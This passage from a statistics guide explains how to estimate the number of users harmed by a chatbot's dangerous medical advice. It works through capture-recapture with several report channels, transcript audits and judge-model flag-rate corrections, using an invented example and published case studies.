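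Suppose 4 of the 12 users on both lists complained only because the poison centre told them to. The analyst can remove those 4 from the complaint list but keep them on the poison centre's, which leaves 116 and 60 cases with 8 in common. The estimate is then 116 × 60 / 8 = 870, which is 270 higher than with the referrals included. Jones and colleagues advise analysts to collect the source of each referral, or at least the dates on which people appeared in each source, and to remove likely referrals before the analysis. The company could ask users on its complaint form how they heard of it. But some people who name the poison centre would have complained anyway, so removing all of them would make the estimate too high.

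Independence also fails when one report replaces another. A user who has spoken to a nurse at the poison centre may feel she has done her duty and not fill in the company's form. If 6 of the 48 callers who did not complain would otherwise have complained, the complaint list would have had 126 cases and the overlap 18, and the estimate would have been 126 × 60 / 18 = 420 instead of 600.

Finally, at least one of the channels must give every case the same chance of being recorded. One is enough if the channels are otherwise independent, though textbooks often require this of both. Suppose the poison centre serves a single country and the chatbot has users worldwide. If harmed users everywhere are equally likely to complain in the app, the share of callers who complained is still a good estimate of the share worldwide, and the estimated total holds. If users abroad complain less because the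 form is in English, the 20% found among callers is too high for the world and the estimated total is too low.

The most serious breach of this assumption is that some users never contact anyone, often because they don't notice that the advice was wrong. The data can't reveal these cases, since a thousand more of them would not change the 120, the 60 or the 12. In the earlier guesses for the steps to a complaint, only half of the users noticed the dangerous advice. If the poison centre also hears only about harm that someone noticed, the estimate of 600 covers only that half and the real total is 1,200.

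### Which way dependence moves the estimate

Dependence is positive when being on one list makes a case more likely to be on the other, as when one channel refers cases to the other. The lists then overlap more than they would if the channels were independent, so they look more complete than they are and the estimated total is too low. Negative dependence, which arises when people complain to one channel instead of the other, shrinks the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

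Positive dependence has other causes too. A newspaper article about the chatbot might print both the poison centre's number and instructions for complaining, or a consumer organisation might forward every report it receives to both channels. *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths*, by the non-profit Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), raises a similar concern that two American lists of people killed by police may have drawn on a common source. Negative dependence can arise when the channels cover different places, as Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020) note in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*.

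Positive dependence seems to be more common than negative dependence. Lum and Ball examined lists of killings from five countries, broken down by place and time. The share of pairs of lists with positive dependence ranged from 68% in Syria to 93% in Kosovo. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017) also describes it as frequent in health and population data with two lists. AI complaints probably show positive dependence too, because a user who notices the harm and blames the chatbot is more likely to use either channel. People would have to use one channel instead of the other very often to cancel out this effect.

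### Varying the odds ratio

An analyst can work out how much dependence would matter by assuming different values for the odds ratio, θ. This is the odds that a case led to a complaint if the poison centre knows of it, divided by the same odds if the centre doesn't. Among the poison centre's cases, 12 led to a complaint and 48 did not. Among the rest, 108 led to a complaint and an unknown number, u, did not. So

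θ = (12 / 48) / (108 / u), which gives u = θ × 108 × 48 / 12 = 432θ.

The total is 168 + 432θ. When θ is 1 the channels are independent and the total is 600, as before.

| Assumed θ | Share of the cases unknown to the poison centre that led to a complaint | Cases on neither list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 216 | 384 |
| 1 | 20% | 432 | 600 |
| 2 | 11% | 864 | 1,032 |
| 3 | 8% | 1,296 | 1,464 |

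All four rows fit the company's data perfectly, because the two lists supply only three numbers (12, 108 and 48) for estimating four unknowns: the total, θ, and the chance of being on each of the two lists. Longer lists would narrow the margin of error around each total without showing which row is right. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) concludes that analysts have to justify their assumption from what they know about how the lists came about, and that they should not give an estimate if they can't justify any assumption.

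The second column of the table may help, because people find complaint rates easier to judge than odds ratios. The complaint rate among the poison centre's cases is 20% in every row. θ = 3 implies a rate of only 8% among the other cases, which is plausible if most people who call a poison centre are frightened and most of the others have noticed nothing.

Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues made such an argument when they estimated civilian deaths in the 1999 Kosovo war. Their data included two sets of refugee interviews, one by an American Bar Association project and one by Human Rights Watch. The first named 1,528 victims, the second 685, and 108 were on both, so the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is about 9,700. The case for independence was that both organisations had interviewed widely in much the same places, and neither had tried to include or exclude the other's witnesses. But Human Rights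 Watch had chosen where to interview partly from reports of abuses, so its list might over-represent victims whom others had also heard about. Assuming a fairly mild dependence, with an odds ratio of about 1.4, raised the estimate by a third, to about 12,900.

Another way to choose θ is to borrow it from similar lists. Lum and Ball did this for the police killings. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics (BJS) had used two lists to estimate 7,427 killings over eight years by assuming the lists were independent. That was doubtful because in 26 states one of the lists found killings only through the media, and a death that made the news was probably also more likely to be on the other list. Lum and Ball took odds ratios from the five countries where they had at least three lists, enough to estimate some of the dependence, and arrived at about 10,000 killings.

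Their total corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. With the same odds ratio, the chatbot's total would be about 1,200. Lists of killings are weak evidence about complaints to a software company, but they do suggest that an odds ratio of 2 or 3 is plausible.

If the 120 complaints are 6% of the harm cases, as guessed earlier, the total is 2,000 and θ would have to be even larger, about 4.2. Either the guesses were too pessimistic or the channels are strongly dependent, and the company can't tell which from these two lists.

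The company can still report a range. Sun and colleagues recommend setting limits on the dependence when no single value is defensible, and they calculate confidence intervals that allow for both those limits and chance. If the company can argue that θ is between 1 and 3, its total is between 600 and 1,464, before allowing for chance in the matches. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* that only random sampling would guarantee that two lists are independent.

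### Separating severe cases from the rest

The two lists can be dependent even if neither channel influences the other. Bhuyan and Chatterjee (2022), in *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data with Heterogeneity*, trace this point to a 1949 paper by Chandra Sekar and Deming. If some cases are more likely than others to reach both channels, the lists overlap too much, even though each case reaches the two channels independently. Severity is an obvious cause, since a user who ends up in hospital is more likely to complain and her doctor is more likely to call the poison centre.

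Estimating the severe cases separately removes this part of the dependence. In the invented example, the company divides the cases according to whether the user went to hospital after the conversation:

| | Complaints | Poison-centre reports | On both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitalised | 10 | 15 | 6 | 10 × 15 / 6 = 25 |
| Not hospitalised | 110 | 45 | 6 | 110 × 45 / 6 = 825 |
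| Sum of the two groups | 120 | 60 | 12 | 850 |

The counts still add up to 120, 60 and 12, but the estimated total is now 850 rather than 600. The difference comes from using the poison centre's cases to judge how often people complain. Of its 15 hospitalised cases, 6 (40%) led to a complaint, compared with 6 of its 45 other cases (13%). Hospitalised cases make up a quarter of the poison centre's list but only about 3% of all harm cases (25 of 850). The pooled complaint rate of 20% therefore gives far too much weight to hospitalised cases, which are the most likely to lead to a complaint. The correct average is 120 / 850, or about 14%.

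This is ordinary positive dependence. If the total is 850, 682 cases are on neither list, and the odds ratio in the unstratified data is 682 / 432 ≈ 1.6. The pooled estimate would have been fine if severity had affected only one channel.

The corrected total is much less certain, however, because each group has only 6 matches. Chapman's formula gives about 753 for the two groups together, with a rough 95% interval of 302 to 1,203. Chance alone could explain the difference from the unstratified estimate of 567, so the main reason to stratify is that there is good reason to expect severe cases to reach both channels. Dividing the cases further by age, language and drug would soon leave groups with one match or none.

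To stratify, the company also has to know the severity of every case on both lists. If the poison centre always records hospital stays but the complaint form has no question about them, the company will misclassify hospitalised users who appear only on the complaint list. It would have to contact complainants to find out whether they were hospitalised.

Stratification can't remove dependence that comes from something nobody recorded. The BJS divided the police killings in its data into groups before estimating the total. According to Lum and Ball, this raised the estimate of killings missing from both lists only from 1,966 to 2,103, while their own allowance for dependence added roughly another 2,600. For the chatbot, the unrecorded variable is probably whether the user noticed the harm, which no list can include for people who didn't.

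### When few or no cases match

With 120 complaints, 60 poison-centre reports and 3 matches, the Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 2,400. With 2 matches it is 3,600, and with 1 it is 7,200. A single caller who happens to use both channels can halve the estimate, so such a figure is too unstable to present as a measurement. The standard error as a share of the total is at most about one divided by the square root of the number of matches, which is 10% for 100 matches and 50% for 4.

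If there are no matches, Lincoln–Petersen requires dividing by zero. Chapman's formula still produces a number, 121 × 61 − 1 = 7,380, but it depends only on the lengths of the lists, so it is almost useless as an estimate of the harm. The analyst can better use the absence of matches to estimate a minimum. If the total were 2,400 and the channels were independent, she would expect 3 matches and would find none only about 5% of the time. She could therefore say that the total is probably at least 2,400, but she could not set an upper limit.

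But she should first look for more mundane explanations. The records may contain too little detail to match, which she can test by following up a few cases by hand. The channels may also serve separate groups of people. If the poison centre covers a region where the app has no complaint form, no case could be on both lists, and 2,400 would be meaningless as a minimum.

If the matching is sound and the channels serve the same people, the company can collect more data before estimating the total. At three matches a quarter, it would have about 12 after a year, provided that both lists cover the whole year and reporting habits stay fairly stable. Until then, it can publish the number of different cases it has found as a minimum (180, if none of the 120 match any of the 60) and leave the total blank.

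## Using three or more channels

For the invented chatbot, the estimated total depends heavily on how complaints and poison-centre reports influence each other, which two lists can't show. A third list supplies some of the missing information. The company has one, the 30 harm cases from press and court records. Once its analysts have matched all three lists, every known case falls into one of seven groups:

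| In-app complaint | Poison centre | Press or courts | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | yes | no | 8 |
| yes | no | yes | 8 |
| no | yes | yes | 4 |
| yes | no | no | 100 |
| no | yes | no | 44 |
| no | no | yes | 14 |
| no | no | no | ? |

These groups contain 182 different cases, and the analysts have to estimate the number in the last row. Statisticians often call capture-recapture with several lists *multiple systems estimation*.

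The simplest approach is to apply the two-list formula to each pair. Complaints and poison-centre reports share 12 cases, which gives 600 as before. Complaints and press records also share 12, which gives 120 × 30 / 12 = 300. Poison-centre reports and press records share 8, which gives 60 × 30 / 8 = 225. There is only one true total, so unless chance has distorted the overlaps, at least two of the pairs must be dependent.

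The press list overlaps unusually heavily with the others. Of its 30 cases, 12 (40%) also led to a complaint, compared with 20% of the poison centre's cases. This is probably because journalists and lawyers take up events that someone has already noticed. If all the dependence between channels is positive, all three totals are too low, so the largest, 600, is the best lower bound.

### Log-linear models

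A log-linear model writes the expected number of cases in each row of the table as a product of factors. The analyst builds it up in four steps:

1. Start with k, the expected number of cases on no list.
2. Multiply by one factor for each list that the case is on.
3. Multiply by another factor for each pair of lists that the case is on. A pair factor of 1 means no dependence between those two lists among cases that the third list missed, and a factor above 1 means positive dependence.
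4. For cases on all three lists, multiply by a final triple factor.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which gives the model its name. The model has eight unknowns (k, three list factors, three pair factors and the triple factor), but the company has only seven counts, so it has to fix at least one factor by assumption. Analysts usually set the triple factor to 1, an assumption they call "no highest-order interaction".

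In the example, it means complaints and poison-centre reports are as strongly linked among cases the press missed as among cases it covered. Of the 30 cases the press covered, 4 reached both of the other channels, 8 reached only complaints, 4 reached only the poison centre, and 14 reached neither. The odds ratio is (4 × 14) / (8 × 4) = 1.75. Of the cases the press missed, 8 reached both, 100 reached only complaints, 44 reached only the poison centre, and an unknown number u reached neither. Setting (8 × u) / (100 × 44) equal to 1.75 gives u = 962.5, so the total is about 1,144 cases.

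Analysts often simplify the model further by setting some pair factors to 1 as well. If all of them are 1, the three lists are mutually independent, and the total N solves

1 − 182/N = (1 − 120/N) × (1 − 60/N) × (1 − 30/N),

which gives about 432. With three lists there are eight such models. The deviance in the table measures how far each model's predictions are from the seven counts, and a deviance of 0 is a perfect fit.

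| Pairs allowed to be dependent | Deviance | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8 | 432 |
| Complaints and poison centre | 5.8 | 315 |
| Complaints and press | 7.6 | 518 |
| Poison centre and press | 6.5 | 492 |
| Both pairs that include complaints | 5.7 | 336 |
| Both pairs that include the poison centre | 4.3 | 357 |
| Both pairs that include the press | 0.4 | 732 |
| All three pairs | 0 | 1,144 |

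The mutual independence model fits badly. If it were true, chance would produce a deviance this large only about 1% of the time. To choose among the other models, many analysts use Akaike's information criterion, which adds 2 to the deviance for every factor a model estimates, and take the model with the lowest score. Here that is the model with a total of 732, which scores 12.4, just ahead of the one with all three pairs, which scores 14.0.

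Choosing the model that narrowly won makes the estimate look much more precise. A rough 95% interval runs from about 430 to 1,400 under that model, and from about 340 to 6,100 under the model with all three pairs. Someone who saw only the chosen model would think the data had ruled out a total of 2,000. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues recommend keeping all the pair factors and accepting the wider interval, because dropping a factor that matters can bias the estimate by any amount.

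Even the widest interval assumes that the triple factor is 1. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, derive a formula for the error if it isn't. With three lists, the estimated number of unseen cases is the true number multiplied by the triple factor. If the factor is 2, the invented chatbot has 481 unseen cases rather than the estimated 962, and the total is 663. If it is 0.5, so that complaints and poison-centre reports are twice as strongly linked among cases the press missed as among cases it covered, there are 1,925 unseen cases and the total is 2,107. The seven counts fit all of these totals equally well.

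### Chao's lower bound

In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao published a method that gives a minimum for the total. It uses only the number of lists each case appears on. In the example, 158 cases are on exactly one list, 20 on exactly two, and 4 on all three.

Suppose that each case has its own chance p of being on a list, that this chance is the same for all three lists, and that the lists don't influence each other. The case then has a chance of (1 − p)³ of being on no list, 3p(1 − p)² of being on exactly one, and 3p²(1 − p) of being on exactly two. Call the numbers of cases on exactly one and exactly two lists f₁ and f₂. If p were the same for every case, the expected number on no list would be

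f₁² / (3 × f₂) = 158² / (3 × 20) ≈ 416.

If p varies from case to case, at least about 416 cases are on no list (by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Differences in severity made the two-list total too low in the same way. Adding the 182 known cases gives a minimum total of about 598.

The assumption that all lists are equally likely to record a case is false here, because the complaint list is four times as long as the press list. Unequal lists raise the estimate. If the invented chatbot had 432 identical cases and three independent lists of these lengths, the formula would give about 494. Negative dependence between lists also raises the estimate, so 598 is not a safe minimum.

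### Latent-class models

The previous section divided harm cases by whether the user went to hospital, which removed the dependence that severity had caused. A latent-class model tries to do the same without knowing which group each case belongs to:

1. Assume that the cases fall into a few hidden groups, for example conspicuous cases and quiet ones.
2. Give each group its own chance of reaching each channel, and assume that the channels are independent within a group.
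3. Search for the group sizes and chances that best reproduce the counts.
4. For each group, multiply its size by the chance of missing every list, and add up the results to get the number of unseen cases.

With two groups and three lists, this means estimating two group sizes and six chances from seven counts. There are many exact solutions. Two of them are:

| Total | Group | Cases | Chance of a complaint | Chance of a poison-centre report | Chance of a press or court record |
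|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Conspicuous | 39 | 52% | 36% | 55% |
| 1,000 | Quiet | 961 | 10% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 2,000 | Conspicuous | 58 | 51% | 34% | 39% |
| 2,000 | Quiet | 1,942 | 5% | 2% | 0.4% |

Both solutions reproduce every count in the company's table, apart from rounding, and so does another with a total of 10,000. The quiet group can keep growing as long as each quiet case becomes less likely to reach any channel. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues prove that a latent-class model determines the total only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups, so two groups require at least four lists.

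Many analysts fit more groups than that anyway. They use Bayesian software that starts from a *prior*, a set of initial assumptions about which group sizes and chances are plausible. The software produces a definite answer, but part of that answer comes from the prior, and collecting more data of the same kind won't remove the prior's influence.

### Why more data does not settle the total

Statisticians call this problem non-identifiability. Binette and Steorts, building on a condition William Link set out in 2003, explain that an estimate can approach the true total only if the pattern among recorded cases determines the share of cases that went unrecorded. Researchers always have to assume this link. A better-fitting model can't confirm it, because fit is measured only on the recorded cases.

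The choice of assumption made a large difference in the Kosovo data. The earlier estimate of about 9,700 civilian deaths assumed that two of the four lists, both from refugee interviews, were independent. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues also analysed the lists under the usual assumption of no highest-order interaction, which gave 16,941 deaths, with a 95% interval of 5,304 to 28,579. They prefer the lower figure because they can defend independence using what they know about the interviews. With four lists, the usual assumption is that certain ratios of odds ratios are equal, and hardly anyone can judge whether that is plausible.

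Differences between cases, such as severity, also violate the usual assumption, and Binette and Steorts show that with three or more lists this can make the estimate too high or too low. In one calculation, they assumed that 75% of cases were on no list and that the chance of being on a list varied moderately from person to person. With three lists, the estimate was about half the true total. This was clearly better than the estimate from two lists, but using four, five or six lists made almost no further difference.

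One remedy is to put limits on the unknown factor. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) develops a method that does this for any number of lists and produces a range for the total, with confidence intervals for both ends. If the company behind the invented chatbot can argue that the triple factor is between 0.5 and 2, its range for the total is 663 to 2,107, before allowing for chance.

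### Migrant deaths in the central Mediterranean

Zens and Sigman (2026) give a careful application of the method in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*. They started from a database of the International Organization for Migration, a UN agency. For 2014 to 2025, it contains 1,562 incidents on this route, in which 25,712 people died or went missing. The database names the sources that reported each incident, and they sorted these sources into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and other non-governmental groups, and the media.

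They then fitted a latent-class model in which each hidden group of incidents had its own chance of appearing on each list. They added a distribution of deaths per incident for each group, so the model could estimate how many people died in the incidents that nobody recorded. The groups stayed the same throughout, but each group's share of incidents could change every summer and winter.

The estimated number of deaths was between 31,922 and 41,413 (a 95% interval), so the database had recorded 62% to 81% of them. It had recorded a smaller share of the incidents, 53% to 72%, because it was more likely to miss small ones. The chance that at least one source reported an incident was slightly above 60% for incidents with few deaths and about 75% for larger ones. Incidents and deaths therefore needed different multipliers.

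Zens and Sigman repeated the analysis with three and five lists, with other ways of dividing up the years, and with 243 alternative sets of prior assumptions. Most results fell within or close to the original interval, which suggests the estimate doesn't depend heavily on those choices. But these checks can't make up for the shortage of lists, because four lists can identify only two groups and the model allowed up to 100. Zens and Sigman warn that the method depends on untestable assumptions.

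Zens and Sigman also warn that all four lists come from one team's notes, which may be incomplete. If the team learned of a shipwreck from a UN agency, it might not have noted that a newspaper had covered it too. A source missing from the notes may still have reported the incident. Zens and Sigman assume that the notes are nearly complete for their four broad categories, and they suggest rechecking a selection of incidents to test this.

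They expect missing sources to make their estimate of unrecorded incidents too low, but are uncertain about the direction for deaths. In the two-list formula, missing some of the overlap between the lists makes the total too high. With three lists, the direction of the error depends on which record is missing a source. If the invented chatbot's analysts overlook the press article about one of the four cases on all three lists, that case moves to the group with only a complaint and a poison-centre report, and the estimate with all three pair factors falls from 1,144 to 824. If they instead overlook the article about a case that otherwise has only a complaint, the estimate rises to 1,293.

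### The dispute over modern slavery in Britain

In 2014 the British government published an estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims of modern slavery. The statistician Bernard Silverman produced it from lists kept by the police, local authorities, charities and others. A five-list version of the data contains 2,744 known victims, of whom 221 (8%) were on more than one list. The estimate was part of the strategy that led to the Modern Slavery Act 2015.

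Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed the data and objected to two steps, one of which was the choice of model. The original analysis started with a model that treated the lists as independent, then added pair factors one at a time if they were statistically significant. This gave an estimate of 11,313 victims, with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. Including every pair factor gave almost the same total, but with an interval of 6,155 to 20,761.

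To see which interval was more trustworthy, they simulated 10,000 data sets in which they knew the true number of unseen victims. The intervals from the model with every pair factor contained that number 94.4% of the time, close to the intended 95%. The intervals from the one-at-a-time procedure contained it 39.1% of the time. That procedure used the data to choose a simple model, then calculated the interval as if that model had been certain from the start.

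They also objected that the analysis had ignored all factors for three or more lists. When they began with the pair and triple factors and removed the least useful ones, they estimated 5,552 victims from the same data, with an interval of 4,407 to 7,485, which doesn't overlap with the original interval. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for estimating modern slavery and suggested following the number of known victims over time instead, since its limitations are at least obvious.

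Silverman had already acknowledged some of this in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery* (2019), which reports that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of them. He also developed a Bayesian method that gave stable results on the data sets he tried. Whitehead and colleagues replied that his Bayesian analyses also set the triple factors to 1, so no evidence could overturn that assumption. Several researchers who use multiple systems estimation, including one who co-wrote the original British study, defended it in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (2020). The critics answered in *Whitehead et al. Response to “Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation”* (2020).

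Binette and Steorts tested the method on real victims. They treated one list as the whole population, hid it, and tried to estimate its length from the other lists. For example, British local authorities knew of 94 victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists, so the task was to estimate the 94 from the records of those 40. They could do this for 11 lists from Britain, the Netherlands and Australia. The typical estimate was 14% to 39% too low, depending on the model. The 95% intervals contained the true number in 60% to 90% of cases, and their lower ends were almost always below it. Assuming that the lists were independent worked about as well as the more elaborate models.

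These results are better than the critics' simulations suggest. But the test is easier than the actual task, because everyone on the hidden list was known to at least one organisation, whereas the victims who matter most for the estimate were known to none.

The objection to the narrow intervals has held up, but analysts can address it by keeping all the pair factors or by allowing for uncertainty in the choice of model. They can't fix the problem of higher-order factors in the same way. An estimate is still defensible if it comes with an explicit range for those factors, or if it is used as a rough minimum when the lists are likely to be positively dependent. Many specialists still want to use the method. Reviewers of British estimates wrote in Policing Insight that the best options were multiple systems estimation or a combination of sampling and well-designed surveys. They added that the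 country needed a new estimate because the law now covers more offences.

### Which AI channels are separate

An analyst can easily find three lists of AI harms, but many lists repeat the same information. For example, a family might sue a chatbot company, newspapers might report the lawsuit, and a volunteer might submit the articles to an incident database. The case would then appear in court files, news archives and the database, even though all three records come from one lawsuit. Cases like this would make the overlap between the lists large and the estimated total far too low.

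Public incident databases rarely count as separate channels. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, drew on the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and the AIAAIC repository. It notes that all three rely mainly on English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. Comparing them would show how thoroughly their editors follow the news, but little about harm that never reached the news, such as a slowly growing dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produces a reportable event.

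An analyst also can't simply copy the Mediterranean study by using the sources named in one database as lists. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database had 962 incidents and 4,743 reports in March 2025, with 1 to 58 reports per incident. These were all publicly available media reports, and newspapers copy one another. The shipwreck database also drew on rescue organisations and coastguards, who could learn of a sinking without reading about it.

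Databases of other kinds of AI failure have similar limits. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) catalogues failures of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies with well-developed disclosure programmes are more visible in it. The paper states that none of its counts estimates how common the failures are.

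It helps to check, for each pair of channels, whether a case could reach one without passing through the other, and whether the same event might have sent it to both. In-app complaints and poison-centre calls do fairly well, since a worried parent can phone a poison centre without the company or a journalist knowing. In-app complaints and complaints to a regulator are a more doubtful pair, because people may turn to the regulator after the company ignores them. Lawsuits, press reports and incident databases do badly on this check.

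Channels that copy one another can be merged into one list, because dependence within a list doesn't bias the estimate. Silverman did this with the records of British police forces and the National Crime Agency, and the invented chatbot's press and court records are combined for the same reason. But merging leaves fewer lists. If the company had only complaints and the combined press list, it could not estimate any dependence between the two.

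Publicity can link even channels that don't copy one another, because one widely read article may increase reports to all of them. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search data to separate real changes in risk from surges in reporting caused by public attention. The company could use the same data to make separate estimates for quiet and busy weeks, if both groups had enough matches. With only 4 cases on all three lists in a quarter, it would need to collect data for longer.

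A search of preprints from 2024 onwards found no capture-recapture estimate of AI harms. Limited access to data is part of the obstacle. Only AI companies have the complaints sent to them and the conversations behind those complaints, only poison centres have records of their calls, and the lists freely available to outsiders come mostly from the news. An outside researcher probably could not produce a credible estimate without the cooperation of at least one AI company and one organisation that hears from harmed users directly.

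## Auditing a random sample of transcripts

A transcript audit can find harm cases that are missing from every list, because it examines the conversations directly. The company behind the invented chatbot has all 2,000,000 conversations from the quarter, and its clinicians can judge a sample of them by the same definition they used for the complaints.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The audit takes six steps:

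1. List every conversation in the quarter, including those that ended after one message. A conversation missing from the list can't enter the sample.
2. Choose the unit, which here is the conversation.
3. Have a computer draw 20,000 conversations from the list, giving each the same chance. Taking every conversation from one Monday would be easier, but people may ask about different things at weekends.
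4. Remove any sign of whether the user complained. Clinicians who know about a complaint may look harder for something wrong.
5. Have two clinicians label each transcript and a third settle disagreements, as they did for the complaints.
6. Calculate the rate and an interval around it.

Sampling by conversation gives heavy users more weight. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected the ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and the middle half had between 15 and 193 conversations. A random draw of conversations would pick someone with 193 about 13 times as often as someone with 15. To learn what share of users received dangerous advice, the company would have to draw users at random and read all their conversations from the quarter.

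When harm is rare, two clinicians can agree on almost every transcript without agreeing on which ones show harm. If each flagged 20 of the 20,000 transcripts and they never flagged the same one, they would still agree on 99.8%. The company should look at how often the second clinician confirms a case the first one flagged, rather than at overall agreement. High overall agreement means more when many transcripts are positive. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports 97% agreement between psychologists who reviewed conversations with the mental-health chatbot Ash, and almost a quarter of those conversations showed a risk of suicide or self-harm.

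Suppose the clinicians find 20 harm cases in the 20,000 transcripts. The estimated prevalence is 0.1%, or about 2,000 harm cases in 2,000,000 conversations. Another sample might have contained 15 cases or 27. To get a 95% interval, the analyst finds the lowest true rate at which 20 or more cases would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the highest rate at which 20 or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time. These rates are about 12 and 31 cases per 20,000 transcripts, so the 95% interval for the total is about 1,200 to 3,100 cases.

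The estimate of 600 from complaints and poison-centre reports is well below this interval. That makes sense if the two channels are positively dependent, or if both miss users who never noticed that the advice was wrong. The audit's main advantage over capture-recapture is that it doesn't depend on assumptions about who complains.

### When the sample contains no harm cases

An audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that the rate is zero, but it does set an upper limit. If the true rate is p, the chance that n random transcripts contain no harm case is (1 − p)ⁿ. The analyst looks for the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

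(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3 / n, which is called the *rule of three*. If 5,000 transcripts contain no cases of harm, the analyst can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3 / 5,000, or 0.06%.

The rule also helps to choose the sample size. To show that fewer than 1 conversation in 10,000 contains dangerous advice, the company needs 3 / 0.0001 = 30,000 transcripts with no harm cases. If one case turns up, the upper limit becomes about 4.7 / n and the company needs 47,000 transcripts, so it is wise to plan for more than the minimum. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million transcripts, which is more conversations than the chatbot has in a quarter.

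All this assumes that the clinicians recognise every harm case they read. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6 / n.

When the company expects to find some cases, the precision of its estimate depends mainly on how many it finds. The margin of error is roughly two divided by the square root of that number, or about 44% for 20 cases. Reducing it to 20% takes about 96 cases, which would require reading about 96,000 transcripts if the prevalence is 0.1%.

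### Why a judge model's flag rate misleads

Reading 20,000 transcripts at three minutes each takes 1,000 hours, and two clinicians have to do it. A judge model can read all 2,000,000 conversations and could be used to count the harms instead.

Suppose the judge model flags 0.6% of the invented chatbot's conversations, or 12,000. Its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity is 0.995, so it flags 90% of the harm cases and 0.5% of the harmless conversations. Nearly two million conversations are harmless, so about 10,000 of the 12,000 flags are false. A company that reported 0.6% as its harm rate would overstate the rate more than fivefold. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

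If the company knows how often the judge model errs, it can correct the flag rate. Call the share of flagged conversations q, the true prevalence p, the sensitivity Se and the specificity Sp. The flags consist of correctly flagged harm cases and wrongly flagged harmless conversations:

q = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.006 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.995 − 1) ≈ 0.0011

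That is about 2,200 harm cases. The trouble is that the result depends enormously on the specificity:

| Specificity | False flags, roughly | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.996 | 8,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.995 | 10,000 | 2,200 |
| 0.994 | 12,000 | 0 |

At a specificity of 0.993, the formula gives a negative number of harm cases. Sensitivity matters much less. Raising it from 0.80 to 1 lowers the total from about 2,500 to about 2,000.

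Clinicians would have to label many transcripts to measure the specificity precisely enough. If they label 1,000 harmless transcripts and the judge model wrongly flags 5 of them, the 95% interval for its rate of false flags runs from about 0.16% to 1.17%. The corrected total could be anything from zero to about 9,800. The clinicians would have to label about 76,000 harmless transcripts to know the false-flag rate to within 0.05 percentage points. Even then, the corrected total could be anywhere from about 1,100 to 3,350, which is no better than the interval from reading 20,000 random transcripts and counting the harm cases directly.

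A model that makes no false flags in a test may still make too many across millions of conversations. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026) gave a large language model 898 discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers work on software together. People had already labelled the discussions as toxic or not, and the model wrongly flagged none of the 696 harmless ones. By the rule of three, its false-flag rate could still be as high as 0.43%, which would produce about 8,600 false flags in 2,000,000 conversations.

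The correction works better for common behaviour, but the interval has to include the uncertainty about the judge. Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026), in *AuAu*, used an equivalent formula to estimate how often language models give authoritarian answers. They repeatedly resampled both the models' answers and the human-labelled test set, recalculating the estimate each time. When the model EuroLLM 9B answered survey questions in its own words, they estimated that 52% of its answers were authoritarian, with an interval from 33% to 100%.

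The labelled transcripts also need to resemble the chatbot's real traffic. If the company tests its judge model on unusually tricky medication questions, the judge will probably raise false flags more often than it does in ordinary conversations about recipes and homework, so the correction would subtract too much.

### Checking both the flagged and the unflagged conversations

The company doesn't need to know the specificity if clinicians check some of the flags. In a two-stage review, the judge model sorts all the conversations into flagged and unflagged groups, and the clinicians then read a random sample from each.

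In the invented example, auditors check 600 of the 12,000 flagged conversations and confirm harm in 90, or 15%. This gives about 1,800 harm cases in the flagged group, with a 95% interval of about 1,500 to 2,200. They also check 5,000 of the 1,988,000 unflagged conversations and confirm none. Up to 0.06% of the unflagged group could still be harm cases by the rule of three, or about 1,200 more. The total is between about 1,800 and 3,000, before allowing for sampling error in the 600 flagged conversations.

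The clinicians have read 5,600 transcripts instead of 20,000, but the result depends heavily on what they find in the unflagged group. Each confirmed case among the flagged conversations represents 20 cases, because the clinicians checked one in 20. If they had found a case among the unflagged conversations, it would have represented about 400.

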